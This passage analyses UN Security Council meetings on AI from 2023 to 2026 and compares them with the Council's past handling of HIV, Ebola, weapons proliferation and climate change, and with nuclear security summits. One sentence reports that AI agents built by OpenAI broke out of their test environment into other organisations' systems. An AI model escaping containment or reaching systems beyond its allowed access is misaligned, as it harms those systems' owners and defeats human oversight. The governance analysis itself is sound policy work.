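The Council has held four formal meetings on AI itself, and in November 2026 a wider debate on technology and conflict.

| Date | Convener | Format | Briefers, apart from the Secretary-General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | Briefing | Jack Clark (Anthropic), Yi Zeng (Chinese Academy of Sciences) |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | Briefing | Yann LeCun (Meta), Fei-Fei Li (Stanford University) |
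| 24 September 2025 | South Korea | Open debate | Yoshua Bengio (Université de Montréal), Yejin Choi (Stanford University) |
| 23 September 2026 | France | Briefing | Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Clément Delangue (Hugging Face) |
| 24 November 2026 | Latvia | Open debate | Representatives of the technology sector |

In July 2023 Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned the Council that the few companies leading the field could not be trusted to guarantee the safety of systems that nobody yet understood. He asked governments to develop ways to test those systems for capabilities, misuse and safety flaws (Lederer, 2023, *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted*). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed calls for a new UN body to help govern AI. The United States warned against governments that use AI to censor and repress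 people. China wanted to keep AI under human control and put the UN at the centre of governance, while Russia doubted that the Council should be discussing AI.

The Council adopted nothing. Guterres set up a group of advisers on AI that autumn, and their work fed into the UN's later agreements, but he had been planning the group before the Council met. Britain had already announced its own AI safety summit in June and was funding a government team to test models. The meeting therefore passes the first check of the influence test only loosely and fails the third. Its clearest effect was that later Council presidents could call a meeting on AI without having to argue that it was a proper subject.

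The American meeting of December 2024 was more optimistic in tone. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, asked for ambitious public investment and a multinational AI research institute, according to Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* (2024). Guterres asked for new prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons by 2026. The United States, with Secretary of State Antony Blinken in the chair, presented its international network of AI safety institutes. Britain and France pointed to their own AI summits. China called for clear guidelines and equal access for developing countries, and objected to rules written by a small group of states. Russia accused Western countries of trying to dominate AI governance and opposed treating AI as a separate subject in the Council.

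The General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain later that month, but one of its committees had already recommended it before the Council met, as Guterres told members at the meeting. The largest change in conduct afterwards came from an election. Within a year, a new American administration was using the Council to argue against the kind of international cooperation that Blinken had promoted there.

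South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the September 2025 debate in person. Guterres set out four priorities: human control over the use of force, coherent rules for AI, protection against AI-made deception in conflicts, and help for countries that lack computing power and training. He also insisted that only humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Bengio told members that if trends continued, AI could surpass most people at most mental tasks within five to ten years. He asked for international red lines, more research on safe AI, and technology for checking compliance, since countries that distrust each other will need agreements they can verify. Yejin Choi, a Stanford computer scientist, wanted smaller models that need less data, and public datasets and computing resources that more countries could use.

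According to the United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)*, Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, stressed resilience, and France cited the Global Partnership on AI, which it had launched with Canada. China spoke against protectionism in technology. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies.

The UN body most closely linked to that debate is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly had created the month before. The meeting gave Guterres a prominent place to ask governments to nominate good candidates for it. He also asked for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but in November 2026 a push by around 100 countries to start negotiating one fell short.

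### September 2026: what the company heads asked for

France's meeting was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. It followed a summer in which AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environment and into other organisations' systems. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, presided. To justify bringing the subject to a body concerned with peace and security, France argued that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses, according to the Center on International Cooperation. This argument is narrower than the claim that AI could escape human control, and it suits the Council better because the Council already deals with the spread of weapons.

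Bengio described the threats of catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that he asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way of reporting incidents, and international agreements that promote AI that is safe by design. He also called for governments to license frontier AI.

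Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that companies should not build a system unless they have strong evidence that they can align it with human intentions, monitor it and keep it safe. He wanted common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks, a fast and accurate system for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to warn each other of new weaknesses.

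Amodei, who spoke by video, wanted to start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as his proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons. He also asked for common tests and incident reports, and for systems of evaluation and verification so that states could assess frontier models themselves and check whether others kept their commitments. Delangue wanted stronger standards for disclosing incidents and suggested requiring companies to share the full record of what an AI agent did.

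Most of these requests need an instrument other than the one that the speakers were addressing.

| Request | Who made it | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definition and reporting of AI incidents | All four, in different forms | An agreed definition, then national law to make companies report |
| Common tests for frontier models | Altman, Amodei | A technical standard, then law or contracts that refer to it |
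| Verification of states' commitments | Amodei | A treaty or a bilateral agreement with inspection |
| Ban on using AI to make biological weapons | Amodei | National law, possibly under a binding Council decision |
| Licences for frontier AI | Bengio | National law |
| Secure channels for warnings | Altman | An agreement among governments and companies |
| Mandatory sharing of agents' records | Delangue | National law |

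Only the ban on AI-made biological weapons clearly falls within the Council's own powers. Amodei's request for verification is the most demanding, and he was vague about who would inspect what. Altman did not tell the Council who would judge whether a company had met his standard of strong evidence, and without an outside judge the company decides for itself. Bengio's request for licensing would settle this, because a company would have to satisfy a regulator before going ahead. The company heads' proposals for common standards are compatible with licensing but do not require it.

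Amodei also promised the Council that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make sure that each technology it released was safe, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). Because the promise was public, anyone can quote it back to him. But Anthropic decides how much slowing is necessary, so outsiders would struggle to show that the company had broken the promise.

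The governments repeated familiar positions. Kratsios told the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand", and urged governments to build up their own expertise and share good practice. RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reported that he saw no reason to halt development or constrain it with new global structures because the frontier was moving rapidly. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reported that he accused some major powers of trying to preserve their technological lead through monopoly and digital hegemony. Barrot called for an international framework, while Russia objected to the choice of forum. According to Hürriyet Daily News, the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, argued that governments could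 not leave public protection to technology companies and promised to make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

The meeting ended without any agreement or common limit on the pace of AI development. The next day President Trump received the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at the White House, and that month the two countries took up a proposal for an alert system for AI safety problems that could threaten national security (ETV Bharat, *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI*, 2026). The proposal resembles what the briefers had asked for, but governments prepare such visits over weeks or months, so one day of speeches in New York is unlikely to explain it. The US government refused global rules in the Council but was willing to discuss a narrow arrangement with its main rival, so the meeting may have made cooperation look less achievable than it was.

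### November 2026 and the new expert group

Latvia made technology the theme of its first Security Council presidency. Its ambassador, Sanita Pavļuta-Deslandes, said beforehand that the Council would leave it to the General Assembly to write global rules for AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*. President Edgars Rinkēvičs chaired the open debate of 24 November, "Conflict resolution in an era of rapid technological change". Mixnews' *Быть на шаг впереди рисков* (2026) reported that he asked that companies test AI models before the public can use them, that independent experts evaluate the models, and that countries share information about incidents.

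Guterres told the Council that killer robots must have no place in the future. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, argued that no AI system could replace people in building trust between parties to a conflict, according to TASS's *Pillars of international security remain relevant despite technological changes*. Vietnam, which has no seat on the Council, used the open format to ask for meaningful human control over AI in decisions on the use of force. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam ready to join UN member states in responsible use* (2026) summarised the common ground as responsible use, human oversight and respect for international law. Almost no government objects to these in principle, which is one reason they have so little effect.

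As of early December 2026, there is no sign that the Council adopted a resolution, presidential statement or press statement on AI after either the September or the November meeting. It is too soon to look for changes in conduct after the November debate. The autumn's more concrete result is a group of diplomats, the Informal Expert Group on technology, peace and security, which Greece and Latvia set up with eight other Council members. It first met on 18 November, six days before the debate, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

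Security Council Report had recommended a group with nearly the same name in March, so the idea cannot have come from the November debate. It probably did not come from the September meeting either, though the ministers' attendance there may have helped the sponsors recruit members. Nobody has published evidence on whether it did. Because the group is informal, its ten members did not need a vote or permission from the other five Council members.

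### Are the meetings worth holding?

One argument for briefings is that they inform the Council's members. Most of the 15 do not host a leading AI developer, and few of their diplomats have technical training. A session with Bengio and three chief executives gives all of them the same account on the same day, and lets a small state question the companies' claims without sending a delegation to San Francisco.

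It is doubtful that governments learn much from these briefings. Delegations usually read statements that their ministries wrote before the briefers spoke, so the expert evidence can hardly affect the replies. Few governments still need a high-level meeting to draw their attention to AI. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's general debate mentioned it, up from five in 2022.

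The meetings' more lasting product has been a record of positions. The American statements of December 2024 and September 2025 show that US policy reversed within nine months. Positions in 2026 also overlapped somewhat. China asked for emergency response and cross-border cooperation, the United States accepted the sharing of good practice, and every outside briefer wanted incident reporting. A diplomat drafting a modest agreement on incidents could begin from those statements. Anthropic's statements are less encouraging. In July 2023 its co-founder asked for ways to test AI systems, and in September 2026 its chief executive asked for common standards for testing them. Governments had built testing institutes in the meantime, but the Council had little to do with it.

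*Aware but Unwired* gives the fullest criticism. It identifies five gaps in how the Council deals with AI:

- members have no structured access to technical expertise
- the Council does not consistently consider AI when it deals with particular countries
- existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible for harm that involves AI
- the Council has not worked out when AI amounts to a threat to the peace under Article 39 of the Charter
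- the Council lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as mediation and monitoring sanctions

A thematic meeting does little about most of these gaps. One afternoon with experts is not structured access, and identifying who is behind an AI-assisted attack takes investigators. The most serious gap concerns particular countries, because the Council exercises its power mainly through its work on individual conflicts, where it imposes sanctions and sends peacekeepers. General speeches about AI do not reach the officials who write the sanctions and peacekeeping mandates. France at least begins to address Article 39 with its argument about dangerous knowledge, which links AI to a kind of threat the Council has recognised before.

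The Center on International Cooperation nevertheless recommends regular briefings, and it wants the Council to use its existing experts to watch for violations that involve AI. The criticism therefore applies to isolated meetings without follow-up. Kratsios's remark about governing what one does not understand also supports part of this proposal, whatever he intended, since a Council that lacks expertise has good reason to acquire some.

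Russia's UN mission objected in September that Western countries predominate in the Council and would try to impose their own self-interested approach on everyone, at the expense of more inclusive specialist bodies, according to РАПСИ's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026). This is a weak warning about binding rules, because Russia can veto them. Only six of the 15 members in 2026 belong to NATO, too few to carry even a procedural vote. Those six also disagree, since France wants an international framework for AI and the United States opposes one.

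The objection is stronger where the veto does not apply. The Council's president chooses the theme, drafts the concept note and proposes the briefers, and in September 2026 France used those powers to fill the list of briefers with North American scientists and executives. Some governments that do not share Russia's motives have the same concern. *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the meeting that developing countries should not merely receive standards they had too little part in shaping.

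Russia also took its own text to the General Assembly, a friendlier forum, where a committee adopted the draft resolution on AI in November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to CNews. The draft calls for wider access to AI for developing countries and warns against monopoly by a few companies and states. It excludes military uses, the part of the subject that belongs most clearly to the Security Council. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December. With 57 states opposed, the committee vote does not show that a larger forum produces consensus on AI.

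The permanent members have been unable to agree on wording about AI, but they have cooperated on a smaller scale. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research set up a centre on AI, peace and security in the summer of 2026, and its director, Robin Geiss, reported that all five had helped to fund it. The new expert group could use the centre's research to prepare questions and draft wording for the Council's work on particular countries. If the group succeeds, the Council will adopt a sanctions or peacekeeping resolution that gives a named committee or mission a task related to AI.

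## What Security Council debates on HIV, Ebola, weapons and climate led to

The Security Council took up unfamiliar subjects before AI. Between 2000 and 2021 it debated HIV, Ebola, terrorists' access to weapons of mass destruction, and climate change. It ordered every government to pass laws to keep those weapons from terrorists, but on HIV and Ebola it only encouraged and urged action. On climate change, a veto stopped the only general resolution that members put to a vote.

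### HIV/AIDS

On 10 January 2000 the US vice-president, Al Gore, chaired a Council meeting on the effect of AIDS on peace and security in Africa. On 17 July the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1308, its first on a health issue, according to a United Nations (2000) press release.

The resolution on AIDS dealt mainly with peacekeepers, the troops that governments lend to UN missions. The Council asked the Secretary-General to improve their training on HIV and urged governments to consider voluntary testing and counselling before sending them abroad. Malaysia had asked for more, including mandatory AIDS training and a strict regime of medical checks. Members also had doubts about the Council's role. Britain, which supported the text, said the Council did not have the primary responsibility for tackling the pandemic.

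The effects on peacekeeping are easy to trace and fairly small. By January 2001 the UN's peacekeeping department had signed a cooperation agreement with UNAIDS, the joint UN programme on HIV/AIDS, according to a later UN release. The department was also producing a pocket card for peacekeepers with basic facts about HIV. International Information Programs, a US government information service, reported that the department was still looking for money to translate the card.

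Some scholars credit the Council with much more. They call it "securitisation" when a leader declares something an existential threat, an audience accepts this, and emergency measures follow. According to *Securitizing HIV/AIDS*, a number of security scholars regard HIV as the first infectious disease to meet all three criteria, starting with the January 2000 meeting. Funding for AIDS did grow. The General Assembly held a special session on the disease in 2001, donors set up a global fund in 2002, and the United States announced a $15 billion programme in 2003.

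But the third criterion requires only that measures came after the declaration, and much else happened around 2000. *Exceptional epidemics* mentions resolution 1308 alongside a US intelligence report on infectious disease, published six months earlier, and the AIDS conference in Durban that July, where activists demanded drugs that poor countries could afford. Peter Piot, the head of UNAIDS, came to the Council straight from Durban. *The history of AIDS exceptionalism* adds that UNAIDS had published its first comprehensive figures in 1998, which gave campaigners their evidence, and that donors were already scaling up aid. The Council probably helped by giving foreign and defence ministries a reason to care about the disease, but nobody has separated its contribution from these other influences.

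### Ebola

Ebola cases in West Africa were doubling every three weeks when the Council met on 18 September 2014. It unanimously adopted resolution 2177, which 130 countries co-sponsored, a record at the time, according to the United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014). The Council determined that the extent of the outbreak was a threat to international peace and security, the first time it had done so for a disease.

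However, the Council took no binding measures under Chapter VII. It put the finding in the preamble, and the paragraphs after that encouraged, called on and urged governments to act. Burci and Quirin (2014) explain in *Ebola, WHO, and the United Nations* that enforcement action had no obvious target in an epidemic and was of doubtful practical value. Both were lawyers at the World Health Organization (WHO), whose advice the Council was backing.

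Much of the Ebola response had started before the vote. The presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone asked the UN for a coordinated response on 29 August. President Obama announced the deployment of 3,000 US troops two days before the Council met. The Secretary-General told the Council on 17 September that he would create a UN emergency mission, and the General Assembly backed it on 19 September. *Between Securitisation and Neglect* credits the UN debate with a "galvanising effect", citing the troops and $5.4 billion from the US Congress, but the deployment was announced before the vote. Congress approved the money in December, after two nurses in Dallas had caught the virus, which probably worried its members more than the UN debate did.

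Grépin (2015), in *International donations to the Ebola virus outbreak*, reports that donors had pledged $2.89 billion by the end of 2014 but had paid only $1.09 billion. Pledges exceeded the UN's requests from late September, which fits the view that the Council's meeting and the leaders' gatherings that month made donors more willing to give. Yet the affected countries did not receive $500 million until at least mid-October. Grépin blames slow contracting rather than a lack of generosity, and a Council resolution does not speed up contracting.

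Travel is a better test of the Council's influence, because many governments did not want to do what it asked. It called on them to lift general travel and border restrictions, which isolated the affected countries and hampered the response. Rhymer and Speare (2016), in *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, checked the rules of 187 states in March and April 2015. They found that 43 barred foreigners who had recently visited a country with widespread transmission, and another 15 imposed other substantial restrictions. Four of these 58 governments had voted for the resolution as Council members. Australia, Chad and Rwanda barred such travellers, and South Korea quarantined them. Australia announced its first visa restrictions on 28 October 2014, less than six weeks after the vote, and denied that they amounted to a travel ban.

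### Weapons of mass destruction and the duty to legislate

The Council went furthest with resolution 1540 of 2004, which requires every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private actors. Its model was resolution 1373, adopted 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Acting under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council ordered all states to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets, deny them refuge and report to a new committee. The Council had created war crimes tribunals and fixed borders in the 1990s, but Marschik (2005) points out in *The Security Council as World Legislator* that those measures always concerned a particular conflict. Resolution 1373 set general rules with no end date. Lavalle's *A Novel, If Awkward, Exercise in International Law-Making* (2005) calls its measures "fully comparable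 to legislation".

President George W. Bush proposed a similar resolution on weapons to the General Assembly in September 2003. According to Arms Control Today, US officials took nearly three months to draft it, another three to win over the other four permanent members, and one more to persuade the ten elected members. The Council adopted it unanimously on 28 April 2004.

A recent scandal helped the draft's sponsors. RFE/RL reported that Pakistan had just admitted that the father of its nuclear weapons programme was involved in a network that sold nuclear parts to North Korea and Libya. Existing treaties placed duties on states but covered private traders much less. Germany's ambassador, Gunter Pleuger, who held the Council's presidency that April, agreed with the Americans that there was a gap in the law. According to a United Nations record, he told reporters that a new treaty or customary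 law would take too long to meet what everyone felt was an "imminent threat". The sponsors also had a deadline, since the presidency would pass in May to Pakistan, the draft's most prominent critic on the Council.

The permanent members also gave up little under the resolution, because it concerns non-state actors, meaning people and groups acting without a government's lawful authority, and doesn't restrict the five countries' own arsenals. States must not help such actors obtain the weapons, must pass and enforce laws that prohibit them from making or acquiring the weapons, and must guard the relevant materials, including at borders and in export trade. Each state chooses its own laws and penalties.

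The sponsors made concessions to get the resolution adopted. China got them to remove a reference to interdiction, the stopping of suspect cargoes in transit. France supported mentioning disarmament obligations in the preamble, as many states wanted. Critics feared that citing Chapter VII would authorize the use of force against states that failed to comply, so Britain said on the record that any enforcement would need a new Council decision. Six governments outside the Council, including Canada and South Africa, had asked for an open debate, and 36 non-members spoke on 22 April. The United Nations' *Concerns over Draft’s Implications Balanced by Widespread Agreement with Intent* records these exchanges. Pakistan voted for the final text but complained of a "long process of restricted consultations" among the permanent five, according to the UN Security Council's record of the vote.

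### What governments did under resolution 1540

The Council set up a committee for two years to follow up the resolution, then repeatedly renewed it, most recently until 2032. The committee's experts keep a table for each country, called a matrix, listing the laws and controls they have found. In its 2011 report, the committee counted 140 states with laws prohibiting the spread of all three types of weapon, up from 65 in 2006. By the 2016 review, 176 of the 193 member states had sent at least a first report on their measures, and by the 2022 review all but a handful had.

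These are the best figures for any of the four cases, but they count laws and reports. The 2016 review covered 64,076 possible measures, or 332 for each state, according to Wang (2025) in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council*. A country can be credited with many of these measures for copying a model statute, without inspecting a laboratory. The 1540 Committee warns on its *1540 Matrices* page that the tables of these measures are not a tool for measuring compliance. Its reviews have also found weaker controls on biological materials than on nuclear and chemical ones.

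Not all of the new laws resulted from the resolution. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, already required its parties to make the banned activities a crime, and Pakistan argued in 2004 that existing treaties could deal with most of the threat. India had begun a process in the General Assembly to keep such weapons from terrorists, and its Permanent Mission to the UN's *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India* (2004) described the draft as a further step in that process. The resolution added a duty on states that had not joined the treaties. It also added a committee that kept asking for reports and matched governments that needed help with those that could give it. The committee cannot impose penalties, and the Council has never punished a state for failing to legislate.

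### The Council as legislator

The UN Charter does not describe the Security Council as a lawmaker. Iran's representative argued in *Statement by Mr. Danesh-Yazdi on the Draft Resolution on Nonproliferation* that the Council therefore had no authority to act as a "global legislature". India feared that Council legislation would upset the balance of power with the General Assembly. South Africa called it unjust for 15 governments to tell the rest to change their legal systems. It also objected that the draft mentioned disarmament, which would have placed demands on the nuclear powers, only in passing.

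Brazil and Algeria took a middle position. Both thought Chapter VII was unnecessary because Article 25 already makes the Council's decisions binding. Brazil also wanted wording that respected the independence of national parliaments. Spain's delegate agreed with the critics that the Council was legislating for everyone, but concluded from this that it should do so only by consensus.

Supporters argued that the Council could act quickly and reach states that would stay out of a treaty, which mattered because terrorists need only one country with weak laws. They could also point out that the Charter places few express limits on the Council once it has found a threat to the peace. Opponents reply that Article 26 gives the Council the specific role of drawing up plans for regulating armaments and submitting them to the members. On that reading, the Council took a power that it was supposed to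 share with the members.

The critics of Resolution 1540 mostly lost the legal argument in practice. India and Pakistan, which had objected most strongly, both filed reports on their laws with the new committee within the year. Wang holds that legislative resolutions misuse the Council's power but still bind states. The critics had more success politically, as Wang finds that the Council has largely avoided such resolutions in the past decade, partly because of the lessons of Resolution 1540 and partly because the permanent members now agree on much less. A government that wants the Council to order every state to regulate AI would face the same objection, with less support from the permanent members than the United States had in 2004.

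### Climate change

Britain held the Council's first debate on climate change on 17 April 2007, with its foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, in the chair. More than 50 delegations spoke, but the Council adopted no resolution or statement. Pacific island states compared the danger they faced to that of guns and bombs. China and a large group of developing countries argued that the subject belonged to the UN's climate treaty and the General Assembly.

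Later attempts to address climate change had modest results. During Germany's presidency in July 2011, the Council agreed a presidential statement expressing concern that climate change might in the long run aggravate existing threats to peace. In a 2017 resolution on the Lake Chad region, it recognised climate change as one cause of instability there and asked for better assessments of the risk. Germany and other members formed an informal expert group on climate and security in 2020, and Greece and Latvia used the same kind of group for technology in 2026.

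On 13 December 2021 the Council voted on a draft resolution from Ireland and Niger, co-sponsored by 113 countries. It would have asked the Secretary-General to build climate risks into the UN's work on preventing conflict and to report back within two years. It would not have required any state to cut its emissions. Twelve members voted for it, China abstained, India voted against, and Russia vetoed it. Russia objected to treating a scientific and economic question as a general security one. India insisted that the climate treaty, where all states negotiate, was the right forum.

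Fourteen years of climate debates produced a vocabulary, some analysis and a few advisers in UN missions, such as the one in Somalia. The agreements on emissions came from the treaty talks, which began in the early 1990s and would have continued without the Council. Supporters can fairly reply that most of them expected the Council only to prepare peacekeepers and mediators for the effects of climate change, not to cut emissions.

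### What separated rules from speeches

The table applies the influence test to all four cases.

| Case | Text or body that followed | Behaviour that changed | Already under way before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS, 2000 | Resolution 1308; a cooperation agreement on peacekeeping | More HIV training for peacekeepers; effect on wider aid unclear | AIDS aid and activism, yes; the focus on peacekeepers, much less |
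| Ebola, 2014 | Resolution 2177; the UN mission came from the Secretary-General and the Assembly | Pledges rose, but at least 43 states barred travellers against the Council's request | Mostly, including the US deployment and the UN mission |
| Weapons, 2004 | Resolution 1540 and its committee | States with laws on all three weapon types rose from 65 to 140 between 2006 and 2011 | Partly, through treaties that required similar laws |
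| Climate, 2007–2021 | A presidential statement, mentions in regional texts, an informal group; a vetoed draft | Some UN missions began to assess climate risks | Emissions policy, yes, in the climate treaty talks |

A recent shock is not enough to make the Security Council impose obligations. Ebola was a worse emergency in September 2014 than nuclear smuggling was in April 2004, but the Council responded to Ebola only with requests. A narrow proposal is not enough either. The HIV resolution was narrow but only advisory, and the 2021 climate draft was vetoed even though it contained little more than a request for a report.

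Resolution 2178 gives a closer comparison. The same 15 members adopted it unanimously in September 2014, six days after the Ebola vote, with President Obama in the chair. It obliged all states to make it a crime to travel abroad for terrorism. Both resolutions followed a frightening summer and had the support of all five permanent members, but the members wanted different things from other governments. Governments can outlaw travel for terrorism by statute, and none of the five would defend people leaving to join a terrorist group. The Ebola resolution called for money, doctors and open borders, which governments prefer to give or refuse as they choose. Human rights researchers criticised some of the laws passed under resolution 2178 as a step backwards.

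A follow-up body seems to matter more after a resolution is adopted than before. The 1540 committee's requests for reports gave officials in national capitals a recurring task and outsiders the only regular count of what governments had done, though the committee did not persuade anyone to adopt the resolution. Nobody kept a comparable count of the travel bans for the Council, so Rhymer and Speare had to find them with a search engine.

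Amodei's proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons is the AI proposal closest to resolution 1540. That resolution already obliges states to prohibit private actors from making such weapons by any means, so a new decision would be worthwhile only if it added duties for AI developers, such as testing models before release. A limit on frontier AI development looks more like the climate case, because the permanent members would be restricting themselves.

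Four cases cannot support a much stronger conclusion. With four possible causes and four outcomes, several explanations fit equally well, and adding resolution 2178 does not change this. The cases are also well known because they led to something or because a veto made news, and dozens of thematic debates that led to nothing are missing. Two other cases suggest where the explanation would hold. Covid-19 was a far larger shock than Ebola, but a dispute between China and the United States over mentioning the WHO delayed the Council's first resolution on it until July 2020, more than three months after the Secretary-General had called for a global ceasefire. In April 2024 the United States and Japan proposed a narrow draft affirming the existing ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, and Russia vetoed it. Because of the veto, agreement among the permanent members is the one condition that must always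 hold. Any estimate of how much a shock, a narrow request or a committee adds is a reasonable guess from a handful of examples.

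## Leaders' summits and voluntary pledges

A government that expects a Security Council veto or an objection in treaty talks can instead invite willing leaders to a summit and ask each for a pledge. The summit has no power to bind anyone, but countries that stay away cannot block it.

Leaders meet for a day or two, but most of the work happens in the months before, when senior officials known as sherpas negotiate a joint text and find out what other delegations will bring. The approaching summit also helps a ministry that wants a facility closed or a law passed to overcome delays by other ministries, because the president or prime minister will soon need something to announce. A second summit then gives leaders a date by which they must report on their pledges. Without one, usually only researchers and journalists check whether the pledges were kept.

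The only penalty for breaking a voluntary pledge is embarrassment. So pledges work best when each government would gain from taking the promised action but keeps putting it off because it costs money or upsets someone at home.

### The Nuclear Security Summits

The nuclear security summits were meant to protect nuclear material from theft. Terrorists are thought unable to produce highly enriched uranium or plutonium, the essential ingredients of a nuclear weapon, so they would have to get them from a state. In April 2009 President Obama promised an international effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. Leaders met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. Laura Holgate, a retired US ambassador, explains in *The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018) that closing facilities and abandoning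 established technologies needed political will at the highest level. The organisers invited 53 countries with very different views on nuclear weapons, and kept disarmament off the agenda because countries were already arguing about it in other forums.

Each Nuclear Security Summit adopted a communiqué by consensus, full of caveats. The more useful promises came from single countries, as "house gifts", and from 2012 also from groups of countries, as "gift baskets". Any participant could start a gift basket, and between three and 35 countries signed each one (Cann, Davenport and Parker, 2016, *The Nuclear Security Summit*). A reluctant government could decline to join a basket but could not weaken it for the others.

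Reporting was voluntary too. Before the Seoul summit, governments rejected a standard template for reports, partly because they associated nuclear security with secrecy. More than 90% of participants nevertheless published progress reports in 2012 and 2014, though the quality varied.

Countries offered 60 house gifts in 2010. They had completed roughly 60% after one year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and more than 90% by the Seoul summit a year later, according to Cann and colleagues. The rise is consistent with a second meeting speeding up delivery, although some projects needed two years anyway. The White House (2016) counted more than 260 pledges from the first three summits and reported that countries had implemented over three-quarters of them.

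Kutchesfahani and colleagues counted more than 935 commitments over all four summits, an average of 18 per state. One extra summit cannot explain the difference between 260 and 935, so the total must depend heavily on what is counted as a pledge. The shares fulfilled are also somewhat flattering, because governments chose their own goals and the organisers let them offer actions they had recently completed.

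The physical results are harder to dispute. The number of countries with weapons-usable nuclear material fell from 32 in 2010 to 24 by the end of 2015 and 22 by 2018. Kutchesfahani and colleagues compare the 22 with an earlier total of more than 50, but much of that decline came before the summits. Over the first six years, governments recovered or eliminated more than 1,500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. Ukraine pledged in 2010 to give up all its highly enriched uranium and did so by 2012, two years before Russia seized Crimea and fighting began in the east of the country.

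The summits also helped bring a stalled treaty amendment into force. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material originally focused on material in international transport. A 2005 amendment extended it to use, storage and transport within a country, but two-thirds of the parties had to ratify the change. Only 18 of the summit countries had done so before 2010, and another 26 then acted on pledges to ratify. Total ratifications rose about fivefold between 2009 and 2016, and the amendment took effect in May 2016, weeks after the last summit.

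The summits pass the first two checks of the influence test and partly pass the third. The United States had been paying to remove and secure nuclear material abroad since the 1990s, and plans to return uranium to the countries that supplied it long predated the summits. Cann and colleagues credit the summits with accelerating this work, which is reasonable because they can point to specific shipments and ratifications that followed specific pledges.

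However, the summits did little about the largest stocks. About 83% of weapons-usable nuclear material was in military hands and outside international mechanisms, according to the *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit. Russia, which holds the largest stock, did not attend the final summit. No binding international rules or inspections existed to verify that nuclear security was effective, and the summits created none.

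### After the last nuclear summit

In 2016 the leaders approved action plans for five existing bodies, including the UN, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Interpol. According to Brookings, a Washington research institute, they also created a contact group of senior officials that would meet regularly and admit states that had not taken part in the summits. Cann and colleagues had warned that the subject could lose political priority if it were handed back to these organisations.

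Events since then mostly support the warning. One of the five bodies, the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, suspended its work after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, because Russia and the United States co-chaired it. NTI's 2023 index still counted 22 countries with weapons-usable material and found that security was getting worse in several of them. The end of the summits is probably only part of the reason. The countries that found it easiest to give up their material did so first, and those that remain include all the states with nuclear weapons.

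The most lasting gains did not depend on further meetings. Uranium that a country has shipped abroad stays abroad, and a ratified amendment stays in force, even if leaders stop meeting. Anyone planning a series of AI summits should therefore try to turn pledges into laws, treaty obligations or funded institutions before leaders lose interest.

### How G7 compliance is scored

The G7 has the longest record of summit promises because its leaders have met nearly every year since the 1970s. The G7 Research Group, based at the University of Toronto, publishes the best-known scores for how well members keep their promises. Each summit produces up to several hundred commitments, and the group selects about 20 it considers important. Its researchers, many of them students, then look for evidence of what each member did before the next summit. A member gets +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0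 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the promise.

The group averages the scores and converts the average *s* into a percentage with the formula 50 × (*s* + 1). The typical result is about 75%, from an average score of +0.5. A government that scores 75% has not necessarily kept three of every four promises, because partly kept promises also raise the score. It would score 50% if it partly kept every promise, or if it fully kept half and broke the rest.

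The score also depends on which 20 commitments are chosen, because a vague promise to "continue supporting" something is much easier to keep than a promise to spend a certain sum by a certain date. The scorers look mostly at what governments did, such as passing a budget or starting a programme, and much less at whether it worked. They do not ask whether a government would have done the same without the summit, so a perfect score could mean leaders promised only what their ministries had already planned.

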